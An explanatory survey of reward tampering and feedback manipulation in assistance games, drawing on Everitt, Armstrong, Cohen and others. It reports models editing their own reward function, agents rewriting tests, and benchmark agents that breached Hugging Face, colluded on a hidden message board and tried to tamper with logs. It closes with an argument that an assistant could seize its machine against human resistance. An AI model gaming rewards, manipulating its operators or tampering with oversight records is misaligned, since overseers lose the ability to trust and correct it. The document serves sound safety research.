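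In one special case that matters for assistants, every route from a piece of evidence to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions. The agent then uses the evidence only to decide what to do, so its only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative.

### Designs that remove the motive

Everitt and colleagues compare several remedies in a toy world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the agent's initial reward function rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1.

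| Design | What the agent maximises | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The reward it receives | Sets both payments to +1 and collects everything |
| Current reward function, allowing for later changes | Future states, as today's function scores them | Leaves the tiles alone but avoids the user |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | The same, as if today's function would guide all its later actions | Leaves the tiles alone and doesn't avoid the user |
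| Direct learning | The reward the user really intends, which it must infer | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | The function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy | Works out what the user would have said, and collects diamonds |

The two designs in the middle of the table score plans with the agent's current reward function. The agent gains nothing by rewriting that function, because the rewritten version wouldn't be used to score the plan. But an agent that accounts for later changes can foresee that a corrected function would make it pursue a different goal, which its current function scores badly, so it has a reason to avoid correction. An agent that ignores later changes doesn't have this reason, but it may put itself in a position where it can't achieve a newly corrected goal.

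Both versions need the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could read the function, the agent might alter the function to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on the reward function itself. The version that allows for later changes also needs the function to carry no information about how the world works, or the agent might change it just to learn from the user's reaction.

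Direct learning has no separate reward function and treats people's feedback as evidence about a fixed goal. Its weak point is that a designer has to supply the rule connecting feedback to the goal, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the rule from data. The counterfactual design avoids this problem, but the agent must be able to learn how the user sets the reward function, and the user must set it the same way in the imagined world as in the real one.

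Input tampering needs other remedies. A reward function based on the agent's whole history of actions and observations can, in principle, reward only the right behaviour, but writing one may be as hard as programming the behaviour directly. The reward could instead depend on what the agent believes about the world, rather than on its sensor readings. An agent rewarded for diamonds would then gain nothing by taping a picture of one over its own lens, because it would know that there was no diamond. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent has no motive to alter the model that produces them.

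Everitt and colleagues prefer these designs to isolating or encrypting the reward process because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences.

### Why the textbook assistance game looks safe

Everitt and colleagues classify CIRL as direct learning. The value of θ is drawn before play begins, so the assistant cannot change it, and the assistant receives no score that it could inflate. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes this approach as an attempt to remove the incentive to game human oversight, whereas most other methods try to strengthen the oversight.

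Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew CIRL next to reward modelling, a form of reward learning in which the system acts while it is still learning. The two diagrams look alike, but they differ in what produces the reward:

- Reward modelling: θ → human feedback → learned reward function → reward
- Assistance game: θ → reward

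In reward modelling, the system maximises a reward function learned from feedback about what the person wants. The system's actions also influence that feedback, and so affect its reward. An assistance game has no learned reward function, so the system's actions can't affect its reward in this way.

The stockroom example shows the effect of this difference. Suppose the clerk, if left alone, always orders the right medicine, patients are equally likely to need A or B, and the supplier has ten boxes of A but only two of B. The assistant can talk the clerk into ordering A regardless of what patients need. A reward-modelling system that scores itself by the clerk's stated choice has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 if it leaves the clerk alone, and 10 if it talks the clerk into A. It gains 4 points by manipulation, even though ten boxes of A are worth 0 to the pharmacy on average.

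An assistant in an assistance game also expects a utility of 6 if it leaves the clerk alone. If it talks the clerk into ordering A, it knows that the order is not evidence about patients. The odds stay even, so any order it places has an expected utility of 0, which is 6 less than if it had not manipulated the clerk.

The general reason is a property of Bayesian updating:

Σ P(aᴴ) P(θ | aᴴ) = P(θ)

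The sum runs over the actions the person might take. On average, the assistant expects its new probability for each θ to equal its old one. It can therefore plan to find out which θ is true, but not to become more confident in a θ that is easier to satisfy.

Giving the person more help does not stop a system that learns from feedback from being able to influence that feedback. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues discuss a proposal to add a second AI system that points out errors and warns the person of manipulation. This may make manipulation harder, but the first system's behaviour can still affect its feedback by changing the person's preferences, and it now has a reason to deceive the second system too.

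### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define exactly what a learning process needs to be safe from this kind of steering. In their terms, a learning process is a rule that gives a probability to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if

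P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. In words, the environment settles which reward function is right, and the history only helps the agent work out which environment it is in. The assistance game fits this definition if θ counts as part of the environment.

Unriggability is a weaker property. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. A learning process is unriggable if the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy the agent could follow, from any point in the game. Otherwise it is riggable, and the agent can push its learning towards a goal it prefers.

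In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker brings a reward of 10, and success as a doctor brings 1.

| What the parents would say | Kind of learning | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, banker or doctor with even odds | Uninfluenceable | The answer is already a fact, whichever parent the child asks |
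| Each says banker or doctor with even odds, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Either question gives even odds, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Riggable | The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced, as the second row shows. An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. Whether or not it swaps, there is a 50% chance that its goal will be a win for white, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and then plays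 to lose.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, with the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour. An agent with a fixed but odd goal to discover would thus behave as the chess player does, though this doesn't make the chess player's learning any more sensible.

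Riggable learning can make an agent act against every goal it might have. If asking the mother in the last row also loses the child a point, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point for becoming a doctor, even though asking her is worse whichever career is right. The optimal policy under an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice.

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid version of the example, in which each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent never asked. It stayed undecided and went for the banker's money, which earned it 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct reward function. A counterfactual agent, whose goal was set by what the mother would have said if asked, earned 0.9. In the second row's situation, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer.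 Its expected reward was 5.2, but if the mother's answer is the correct one, it actually earned 2.45, while the counterfactual agent earned 5.0.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to pursue whatever goal someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the goal itself. If it must instead pursue the goal that someone would have written had nobody switched it on, forging a message gives it no information about that goal. But much has to be right in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

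### Does CIRL only learn?

*(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that CIRL has the same fault as other ways of learning values. CIRL assumes little about the person except that they know the utility function. An assistant that can predict and manipulate people could therefore force them to confirm, in words or actions, whichever utility function is easiest to maximise. It could also redefine concepts such as "bias" and "knowledge" to fit that function.

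Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, replied with an example. An assistant believes there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. The person will say whether they like it, and the assistant assumes they answer correctly 80% of the time, whether or not it has given them the drug. Heroin is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't, and going without is worth 0. The assistant doesn't give the drug, because doing so has an expected utility of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 and it would learn just as much without giving it.

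Expecting an answer from the person doesn't change this calculation. The assistant expects a "yes" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. A yes would raise its probability that the person likes heroin to about 73%, and a no would lower it to about 14%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each answer is, is the original 40%.

Taylor then tried to reconstruct an agent that would behave as Armstrong feared. The agent uses one model, P, to predict what the person will do, and another, Q, to interpret what the person does as evidence of what they want. P correctly predicts that someone who has had heroin will say they like it. Q is the 80% rule. With the same numbers, the agent is certain that it will hear a yes if it gives the drug, and plans to treat that yes as a 73% chance that the person likes it. It gives the drug because it scores doing so at 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5, or about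 2.3. The score would be positive as long as P put the chance of a yes above about 61%.

This agent has a motive to manipulate, but its two models contradict each other, since Q gives a yes only a 44% probability. Taylor objected that this was not CIRL, and that nobody had proposed it as a good way to learn human values. In CIRL, the same model is used both to predict the human's behavior and to interpret it.

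Paul Christiano, who also took part in the discussion, argued that an assistant whose model accounts for its influence on what the person says will discount whatever it caused the person to say, while an assistant whose model leaves out that influence will expect no benefit from trying to exert it. In the stockroom, an assistant that wrongly believed the clerk couldn't be persuaded would expect 6 whether or not it tried. Christiano thought the behaviour Armstrong described could arise only if the updating rule were written directly instead of derived from a model, or if the person's values depended on what the assistant does.

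Armstrong answered that Taylor had reconstructed the wrong agent. Suppose that under Q, people always act in their own best interests, and under P, people who have had heroin forced on them will take more, while others will not. The two are compatible if people want heroin only when someone has forced it on them. The agent then has a consistent model in which giving a person the drug serves their fixed preferences.

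This agent would do serious harm because it holds a false belief about θ, which it reached by assuming that people are perfectly rational. It isn't steering its own learning, so Armstrong's title claim, that CIRL does something besides learning, fails for the game as defined. The practical worry remains in a different form, because someone has to write the consistent model. Christiano called that very difficult, and Armstrong had not seen a decent proposal for one.

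The two-model agent may also be less strange than Taylor and Christiano thought. Everitt and colleagues point out that the usual rule for interpreting human actions, Boltzmann-rational choice, doesn't describe data that the assistant has tampered with. A builder could easily combine that rule with a separate system that has learned from data how people respond to pressure. The result would be Taylor's agent, with the learned system as its accurate P and the Boltzmann rule as its naive Q.

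### Motives that remain

The influence diagrams support the claim that an assistant with a correct model has no reason to change which θ it infers, though it may have other reasons to influence the person. That claim is narrower than what Laidlaw and colleagues write, which is that assistance games remove incentives for deception.

Direct learning leaves the assistant with a motive to get more information about the person's preferences by making their behaviour more revealing. Everitt and colleagues think this is usually desirable, but the same motive would also give the assistant a reason to forcibly interrogate someone about their preferences.

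The result that information is the only motive left also requires that the person's feedback affect only the assistant's beliefs and that utility not depend on the feedback itself. The second condition rules out proximal models, in which human actions matter through their effects on the assistant's own machine. The first usually fails in an assistance game, because the person's actions also change the world. The clerk's order tells the assistant about θ and also brings a box of medicine, so the assistant has a reason to influence the order to affect what arrives. The clerk will welcome this influence if the assistant is pointing out a mistake.

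*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) contains an example in which an assistant does better by manipulating its operator. The operator wants one of three actions, each equally likely, and reports which one. If the assistant manipulates the operator, the report shifts by one place in a cycle. An assistant that knows this can reverse the shift without losing information. The payoffs in the example favour manipulation, so the optimal CIRL policy is to manipulate the operator and decode the report, for an expected utility above 2/3. Leaving the operator alone and obeying the report would give exactly 2/3.

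The optimal policy depends on the assistant knowing exactly how manipulation distorts the report. If manipulation shifts the report differently than the assistant expects, the assistant decodes it wrongly and expected utility falls to −2/3, worse than the 0 from shutting down. The obedient policy still gets 2/3.

Assistants can also have a motive to tamper when they work for different people. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, describe two people who each have an assistant that makes vaccines. The people differ in how much they value two types of vaccine, and each assistant can make 90 of one type or 50 of each, with the same payoffs as in the paperclip game. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the other team's human withholds honest feedback. It gains by corrupting what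 the other assistant learns, though it has no interest in corrupting its own learning.

Ward and colleagues suggest that assistants should assume people want similar things, which makes a stranger's honest behaviour useful evidence. In their game this works if the two people's values of θ differ by no more than 1/18. If such people still prefer different types, both must be close to indifferent, and 50 of each suits them both. An assistant that sees both honest answers can work this out, so a threat would deprive it of useful information. The protection weakens as the assistant becomes surer of its own person's θ, because it then has less to learn from anyone else.

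### What AI systems have done

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that an incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour. A system may be unable to act on the incentive or may never have learned to. The evidence so far comes from systems working towards a computed score, so it bears on the ordinary agent in the grid, not the assistance game.

In an early experiment, described in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game, starting with simple flattery. Some of the models went on to edit their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1% of trials, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it. In a discussion of the paper on the LessWrong forum, a reader who went through the samples found most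 of them fairly innocent. The reward file contained only an instruction to return −10, which looks like a mistake, and the model often seemed to be doing its best with a confusing task.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews this experiment together with a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues, who found reasoning models gaming their tasks. It rates the evidence from the two studies as consistent but weak. The studies measured different things, and Denison's models had gone through artificial training that might never occur outside the experiment.

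In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models learning to write code could edit the test that scored them, and during training they rewrote it so that it no longer checked anything. The researchers deliberately gave them this access to make the behaviour easy to study, and note that real coding systems don't usually allow it. The experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach models to tamper with the test when they have access to it, but not how often they have such access in practice.

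In July 2026, agents at OpenAI found such routes without anyone setting them up for the purpose. While working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI initially said they were trying to steal solutions, according to The Decoder. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the benchmark was scored.

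According to Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately shared an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheats, and some of this work involved trying to tamper with logs. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this was attempted input tampering, because the agents left the scoring rule in place and tried to change the evidence it relied on.

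A benchmark score is not necessarily a reward, and agents in an evaluation may not be learning from it. But Everitt and colleagues argued in 2019 that a trained system acts as if it were still maximising the reward it had in training, even when no reward arrives. Training that rewarded high scores could therefore produce agents that pursue scores elsewhere, although we can't tell from the incident alone whether this was the cause. The investigators also quote an agent that saw what another agent was doing, called it malicious, and took no part.

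## How do a person's actions reach the assistant, and what can it believe about their purpose?

In the textbook game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined in 2016, the assistant observes the person's action directly, with no keyboard, camera or file in between. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, illustrates this kind of simplification with two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Emmy lives in the real world, where no clean boundary separates her inputs and outputs from everything else. The assistant in the textbook game is in Alexei's position, but an assistant that runs on a pharmacy's computers is in Emmy's, because it learns about the clerk through equipment it may be able to affect.

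### The path of one keystroke

When the clerk presses the key for one box of A, the keyboard sends a code along its cable to the terminal, where a program turns the code into an order. From there the path forks:

- ordering program → supplier → box on the shelf → patient
- ordering program → log file → assistant's memory

The clerk presses the key to help the patient. Each order normally produces a box for the patient and a line in the log, which the assistant reads. But an order produces only the line if the supplier has run out, and only the box if the terminal's disk is full. The clerk can also get a box without touching the keyboard, by phoning the supplier.

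Companies do keep records like this one. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, reports that Meta announced a tool in April 2026 to log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks as training data for AI models. The company argued that agents meant to do everyday computer tasks need real examples of people doing them. After a petition with more than 1,500 signatures, Meta let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time, so a gap in the record no longer meant that nobody was typing. By September the company had suspended the programme, following protests and a leak that exposed the collected data internally, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta was collecting training examples rather than informing one assistant about one person, but its record, too, was a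 physical thing that people could interrupt or copy without changing what anyone had typed.

### Distal and proximal models

An assistant that never observes utility has to rely on a hypothesis about what produces it. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher then finishing a doctorate at Oxford, described two kinds of hypothesis in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Cohen explained them in words, but they are easier to compare in symbols. At step t, let hₜ be the person's action, aₜ the assistant's action, oₜ what the assistant observes, and uₜ the utility. A model ν takes the actions of both players so far and gives probabilities for the observations and the utilities:

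ν(o₁…oₜ, u₁…uₜ | h₁…hₜ, a₁…aₜ)

In the stockroom, the assistant observes the lines in the log and the stock count. It can check a model's predictions against these, but it never observes u.

In the stockroom as first described, θ determined whether patients needed A or B, and everyone assumed that the utility came from boxes of medicine. With a model of this kind, the assistant also has to work out whether the utility came from the boxes.

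Cohen introduced the distinction with an example from reinforcement learning. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that represents how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number from the image and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent could conclude that its reward equals the number on the box or the number in the camera's image. Cohen calls the first a distal model and the second a proximal one, because the camera is closer to the agent's computation. The terms come from the "problem of distal content" in philosophy, the puzzle of why a thought about a tree is about the tree rather than the light reaching the eye.

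The same division applies when the evidence consists of human actions that a machine has recorded. Under a distal model, people chose those actions for their effects on the outside world. But the actions also reliably caused human-like actions to be entered into the assistant's machine, and under a proximal model, people chose them for that effect. An assistant that acted on the proximal model would look after its record instead of the pharmacy.

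There are other hypotheses in between. Cohen mentions one in which the reward is the number sent down a particular wire. For a clerk who orders A, the possibilities include these:

| What the utility depends on | What is worth +1 | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | A patient who gets a box of A | Distal |
| The shelf | A box of A that reaches the shelf | Distal |
| The keyboard | A press of the A key | In between |
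| The cable | A code for A on its way to the terminal | In between |
| The log file | A line for A in the file | In between, or proximal if the file is on the assistant's own machine |
| The assistant's memory | A line for A that the assistant's machine receives | Proximal |

In every row, the equivalent for B is worth −1. Most of these hypotheses sound absurd because we know from our experience of people, not from the keystrokes alone, that nobody types for the sake of a cable.

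Unlike the magic box example, where the box, the camera and the wire form a single causal chain, the stockroom has the shelf and the log on separate branches. Neither causes the other, and they agree only because the same key press produces both.

### Why ordinary data fit both

Bayes' rule for two rival models is simplest in the form of odds:

P(distal | data) / P(proximal | data) = P(distal) / P(proximal) × P(data | distal) / P(data | proximal)

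The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which contains everything the evidence contributes. The shelf model and the memory model from the table differ only in utility, so key presses turn into boxes and log lines the same way in both. The models can therefore fit the data differently only if they assign different probabilities to the clerk's choices.

Under the distal model, in which utility comes from boxes, the Boltzmann-rational clerk with β = 1 orders A with probability 0.88 when patients need it. Under the proximal model, an order for A brings one line, worth 1, and an order for B brings one line, worth −1, so the probability is again 0.88. The likelihood ratio between the two models is therefore 0.88/0.88 = 1, and it is still 1 after a hundred orders.

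The argument holds for other numbers too. Suppose that in every past situation, each action available to the person would have led to the same total utility under both models. The Boltzmann formula then gives each action the same probability under both, so every factor in the likelihood ratio is 1 and the final odds equal the prior odds.

The assistant still learns about the medicines. Suppose it starts with a 90% probability that boxes matter and a 10% probability that received lines matter, with even odds between A and B in each case:

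| Hypothesis | At the start | After one order for A | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes matter, and A is the right medicine | 45% | 79.3% | 88.4% |
| Boxes matter, and B is the right medicine | 45% | 10.7% | 1.6% |
| Lines matter, and A is the right medicine | 5% | 8.8% | 9.8% |
| Lines matter, and B is the right medicine | 5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The assistant becomes almost certain about A, while the total for boxes stays at 90% and the total for lines at 10%.

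A proximal model has to be fairly detailed to predict the clerk's orders as well as the distal model does. If the clerk wanted lines in the log and didn't care whether they were for A or B, the clerk would order each half the time. Ten orders for A in a row are about 140 times as likely under the distal model as under this simple proximal one, so the assistant would soon reject the simple model. It wouldn't reject the memory model, which gives the right value to each kind of line.

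### Where the proof can fail

The proof requires the two models to agree about every action the person could have taken, including those not taken. Suppose the clerk can also phone the supplier for a box of A, which leaves no line in the log. The assistant can detect a call because the stock count rises without a matching line in the log. Under the distal model, phoning is as good as typing, and the clerk phones 47% of the time. Under the proximal model, phoning is worth nothing, and the clerk phones 24% of the time. One call therefore nearly doubles the odds in favour of the distal model.

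But by the same calculation, typed orders are evidence for the proximal model. If the clerk could phone but types every time, each order multiplies the odds of the proximal model by 1.42, and ten orders multiply them by about 33. The clerk may actually type because it is quicker, which the assistant's model of the clerk left out. If the alternative to typing an order were instead to add a false line to the log without ordering anything, a clerk who cared about lines would often do that. Ten honest orders would then shift the odds by the same factor towards the distal model.

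Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a general version of this problem, in which a learner chooses several environments and watches how someone behaves in each. If the learner can vary the consequences of actions freely, it needs only a small number of experiments, growing only logarithmically, to recover the person's utility function as fully as theory allows. It can't do this by watching behaviour in one fixed environment. Past orders in the stockroom come from a single environment, in which typing an order always produced both a box and a line. Orders from an environment in which typing produced only the box or only the line would reveal much more, provided the clerk knew about the change.

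A milder form of this problem already arises in systems that watch people use their computers. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a system that infers a person's long-term goals from screenshots. The researchers found that observation alone is rarely enough to identify these goals, because the same action can serve many of them, so Tempo lets people correct its conclusions. In a week-long trial, 14 participants recognised the resulting goals as their own. Corrections are a sensible way to decide between ordinary goals, but they help less with the choice between distal and proximal models, because a correction is also something the person enters into the machine. An assistant could interpret it as a wish to improve the assistant's understanding or as a wish for the corrected text to appear in the file.

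### What changes when the reward is visible

A reinforcement learning agent can escape this deadlock because it observes its reward. *Embedded Agency* describes AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, which receives an observation and a reward from its environment after every action. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen gives the example of placing a piece of paper with a different number on it between the magic box and the camera. If the agent's reward matches the number on the paper, the distal model has made a wrong prediction. Cohen regards the two models as equally correct as long as nothing interrupts the channel.

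A few such observations are enough to overturn a strong prior. Suppose an agent starts by thinking the distal model is 1,000 times as likely as the proximal one. The distal model gives a 1% chance that the reward will match the paper, to allow for faults, and the proximal model gives 99%. Two matches multiply the odds of the proximal model by 99 × 99 = 9,801, raising its probability from about 0.1% to about 91%.

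Accidents can have the same effect if the system observes the signal it is learning to predict. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes a person who teaches an AI system to recognise strawberries by pressing a button whenever one appears. One day the person slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button when a scarf appears. A system that keeps improving its predictions will move towards a theory of what causes button presses, because no theory about strawberries explains the scarf's label.

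If a disk fault in an assistance game erases the line for a box that did arrive, the utility is 1 under the distal model and 0 under the proximal one. The assistant observes neither number, so it has to wait for the clerk's reaction. A clerk who knows about the fault will type the order again if they care about lines, and leave it if they care about boxes. Accidents here therefore favour whichever model better explains what people do next, whereas in the strawberry example they automatically favour the proximal model.

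*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how much depends on people's reactions to rewards the assistant cannot see. In its game, a person repeatedly chooses among several levers without knowing how much each one pays, and learns from the payouts. The robot sees which lever the person pulls but not the payout. With the robot's help, a person whose choices reveal more about the payouts can do better than someone who plays better alone. Even in this game, the robot sees the pulls directly rather than through a log.

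### What the prior depends on

If ordinary data don't change the odds, the assistant's belief about boxes and lines comes from its prior. Cohen expects the prior to depend on how complicated each model is for a particular agent. A chess program can explain its rewards by the rule that winning brings reward. The proximal alternative would have to include a planet, a computer on that planet and a procedure by which the computer decides who has won. That model is so much more complicated that a rational agent would ignore it. But an agent that works in the real world may need to understand computers and cameras anyway, so adding that the camera's reading determines the reward would make its model only slightly more complicated.

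A common way to build this preference for simplicity into a prior is to halve a model's probability for each extra bit needed to write the model down. The odds against the proximal model are then about 1,000 to 1 if it needs ten more bits than the distal one, and 4 to 1 if it needs two more.

One of Cohen's interviewers asked whether designers could resolve this during training by covering the camera a few times and telling the agent that those readings didn't count. Cohen replied that they would need a signal for this, such as a button. The proximal model could then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits both the old and the new data. But this model would be slightly more complicated, and Cohen was interested in whether designers could add enough such complications to make an agent disregard it.

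Cohen thought that inverse reinforcement learning generally faces the same problem, but that the proximal model might be less plausible from the start when the evidence is human action. The interview doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that people stocked pharmacies long before anyone logged their keystrokes. A model in which clerks work for the sake of the log needs a separate explanation for earlier clerks, while a model in which they work to supply medicine explains both groups. An assistant with broad knowledge of human life could take this into account more easily than one that had seen only the log.

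### Recognising a human action

The models above take the person's actions as an input, so they assume the assistant knows which events were human actions. Cohen pointed out in 2019 that typical inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume a world with a limited number of states, and often don't specify how raw data become a record of human actions or which other actions the person could have chosen. Even one of the simplest proposals for filling this gap had problems.

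Cohen had not seen anyone warn that this might undermine the whole approach, but the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans had already examined it in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning. They imagine a system that learns from a video of two pilots. The video doesn't separate what the pilots do from the state of the cockpit, and an important action may be as slight as a nod. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, it isn't clear whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values. A ready-made program for recognising actions will have some answer built in, which the learning system cannot correct from its data because it never observes the mental processes that connect values to behaviour.

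Recognition has since improved a great deal, at least on screens. The model in *Watch and Learn* (2025) takes two consecutive screens and predicts which of six basic actions, such as clicking, scrolling or typing, the user performed between them. If the user typed, it also predicts the text. It was trained on about 600,000 examples. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) recovers clicks, drags, scrolls and typing from ordinary screen recordings, with the time of each. Its training data paired screen recordings with logs of mouse and keyboard events, so for this system an action is anything the mouse or keyboard registered, which includes an accidental key press but not a clerk's glance at the shelf.

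Some assistants skip this step and infer the user's purpose directly from what is on the screen. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, 2025) describes a system that turns unstructured evidence, such as screenshots, into statements about the user's behaviour, beliefs and preferences, each with a level of confidence. In *Deep Personalization* (2026), a desktop assistant receives a few recent screen images and must describe what is happening and infer the user's immediate goal. Neither system needs a list of human actions, but both depend on images that the user's machine produces.

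Steinhardt and Evans consider logs of clicks and scrolls more promising than video, though these only cover what people do on computers. They also point out that mistakes about which actions were available distort the assistant's conclusions. If the assistant thinks someone could have done something and didn't, it may infer that the person disliked the result. In the stockroom, if the phone had been broken all along and the assistant didn't know, it would treat ten typed orders as strong evidence that the clerk cares about lines in the log.

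If a designer avoids the recognition problem by defining a human action as a line in the log, anything that writes a line counts as the clerk acting, including an automatic reorder or the assistant itself. The test in *Agents and Devices* (2018) might help tell some of these sources apart. It uses a form of inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the probability that a sequence of behaviour came from an agent pursuing a goal. But someone must first separate the agent's inputs from its outputs in the data, which is much of the difficulty.

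### Is an ideal Bayesian assistant worth studying?

Cohen's 2019 argument was part of a broader proposal that researchers specify a complete system, including the part that identifies human actions, and ask whether an idealised Bayesian agent built that way would be safe. Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, disagreed. He said that researchers there did not think inverse reinforcement learning was nearly complete, and were not planning simply to run it and find the one true utility function. He also thought that an agent like AIXI was the wrong thing to test, because aligning one looked hopeless and the systems people actually build would look nothing like it.

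Cohen replied with an argument in three steps:

1. An agent can achieve goals in our world only to the extent that its model of the world is close to the truth. The model need not be perfect, but its error should be of about the same size as a typical person's.
2. Bayesian reasoning over a large enough set of hypotheses, including the true one, converges to the truth. A competent agent's model will therefore be about as close to the Bayesian model as it is to the truth.
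3. If the Bayesian version of an idea is unsafe, a real system based on that idea will either be incompetent or roughly approximate the Bayesian version. Without some special reason to expect otherwise, it will be unsafe too.

Cohen thought failures would be easier to spot in the ideal version. Shah said the argument would plausibly hold if an agent divided into goals, a model of the world and a planner, but rejected that assumption. Today's assistants give some support to both views. A large neural network that reads screenshots looks nothing like AIXI, but Shaikh's system keeps an explicit store of beliefs about its user, with confidence levels that it revises with new evidence.

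Whatever the agent's structure, Cohen's argument leaves open how likely the agent will consider the proximal model compared with the distal one. Bayesian reasoning converges to the truth about things the agent observes, and both models make the same predictions about the log and the shelf. Two assistants could therefore predict the stockroom equally well while one considered the proximal model as likely as the distal one and the other considered it a thousand times less likely. Which of these assistants a company builds depends on the prior, or on whatever acts as a prior in a trained network, rather than on competence. Analyzing an ideal agent can show what would follow from taking the proximal model seriously, but not whether a real assistant will do so.

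Cohen acknowledged in the same exchange that even unlimited data would not make a Bayesian agent certain of the utility function. Shah asked why that would matter if the agent was certain about what to do. In the stockroom, the uncertainty doesn't matter as long as the assistant can only order medicine. Ordering ten boxes of A is the best choice even for an unsure assistant, because they are worth a great deal if boxes matter and nothing if only the clerk's lines do. If the assistant can also write to the log, the two models favour different actions.

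## When would an assistant interfere with the record of human actions?

Once the assistant can write to the pharmacy's log, it has to choose which model to optimise for. It should order medicine under the distal model, but under the proximal model it should make sure that lines for A keep reaching its machine, most reliably by controlling the machine. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Michael Cohen said that an assistant optimising for the proximal model would take over the machine so that human-like actions continue to appear on it. A script could type these actions, since they would only need to look human.

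The clerk typed every past line, so the data also fit a version of the model in which only genuine key presses count. An assistant that believed this version would gain nothing from using a script, but it would want to keep the clerk typing.

### Six assumptions

Cohen built the argument for reinforcement learners. Restated for an assistant, it needs six assumptions:

1. The assistant forms hypotheses about what it should maximise at least as well as a person would. Otherwise the proximal model might never occur to it. Cohen's example is an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To score well, it has to work out in the first few attempts what earns points.
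2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Such an agent takes an unlikely hypothesis into account when acting on it or testing it is cheap. It would ignore one that was a billion times less likely than its rival if it cared only about the next five rewards.
3. It has no overwhelming bias towards the distal model at the start. The proximal model need not be the likelier of the two, only likely enough to affect the assistant's plans.
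4. Testing the models against each other costs little. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent can usually come up with a cheap experiment.
5. Some course of action would give the assistant secure control of the machine. Cohen considers this probable for any agent with a wide enough range of actions, and expects a very advanced agent to find it.
6. The assistant would win the resulting contest with people, who would try to stop it.

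Assumptions 5 and 6 matter because limited tampering would fail. If an agent rewrote one memory cell and people noticed, they would switch it off. An agent with a long horizon would therefore have to stop people from interfering, and that task would never end. When an interviewer suggested that sealing off the camera might be enough, Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. An article in The Conversation by researchers who made the argument describes a fortress around the camera, with the agent competing against people for every joule of usable energy.

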